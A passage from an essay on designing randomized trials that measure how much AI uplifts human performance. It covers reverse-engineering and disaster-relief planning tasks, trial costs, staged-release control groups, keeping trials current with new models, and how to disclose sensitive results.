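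For reverse engineering, researchers could write two programs that store weather readings in undocumented file formats, and keep both offline until the trial begins so that no model could have trained on them. Each participant would analyse one program with AI and the other without it, in random order, and record on a standard form the position, type and meaning of every piece of data. Software would then use the form to read 1,000 hidden files and count the errors, so a persuasive but false report would not score well. A pilot would have to show that the two programs are about equally hard. Adding larger programs would show whether AI still helps as much when the code no longer fits in its context window.

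For operational planning, teams of three could plan how to bring water, food and tents to 20,000 people after an imaginary flood. A simulator would run each plan 200 times with random breakdowns and road closures, and the main outcome would be the share of people supplied within 72 hours. The map would contain some errors, which teams could find by spending planning time on enquiries. This would test whether people who trust an AI's plan check it, a problem that GAO's investigators found in the attack plans.

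As in the branch library example, experts would also score the relief plans before the simulation, to test whether their scores predict which plans work. Each team would count as one result, so 300 people would provide only 100 results. The simulation would have no opponent, so it couldn't measure how well people plan against someone trying to stop them.

### Cost, speed and disclosure

Large trials are expensive. At $50 an hour, a trial as long as Active Site's (39 four-hour sessions) would cost $7,800 per participant in pay alone, or $6.7 million for 860 people. Paying 320 people for a 16-hour bottleneck trial would cost about $260,000. Several companies and governments could also split the bill for an occasional full trial, which would cost little compared with developing a frontier model.

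Staged releases can sometimes give companies a comparison with little extra work. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often release a product in stages because they can't give it to everyone at once. If the order doesn't depend on customers' skill or enthusiasm, customers still waiting can serve as a control group. This suits research on productivity or cyber defence much better than research on misuse, where nobody can observe most of the outcomes.

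Trials are also slow, and a new model may be released before the results are ready. Researchers could keep a trial running, enrol new people every month and randomly assign them to the latest model or to a control group. They couldn't safely reuse an old control group, because search engines and people's habits change. Tests of AI alone are faster, so researchers could run them on every new model and follow up with a human trial if a score rises sharply. They can also have AI agents attempt a new task before people do, which may cheaply reveal mistakes in the task's design.

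Even with these methods, a trial may not finish before a company releases a model. The company would then have to decide whether to release it based on agent tests, older trials and expert forecasts, and should treat the missing trial as a reason for caution. If the trial finishes after the release, the company can still use the results to check how accurate those forecasts were before it releases the next model.

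Disclosure is harder to resolve, because publishing everything about a dangerous task could help an attacker, but withholding details makes the result hard to interpret. One interviewee said that company reports often leave basic questions unanswered: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, three of which the interviewees didn't expect to be published, for security or commercial reasons. If studies that find large uplift are the most likely to stay secret, the public record will make AI look safer than it is.

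If researchers registered every trial publicly before it started, readers would at least know that a result exists. Researchers could publish the number of participants, the time allowed and the kind of comparison without describing the task. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies give more sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Readers would still have to trust that body but would no longer depend on the company's word alone. Before they start, outside researchers can also negotiate a right to publish, although a company that controls access to the model may refuse. Harmless tasks like the pump and the weather files largely avoid the problem, because researchers could publish everything once the trial is over.
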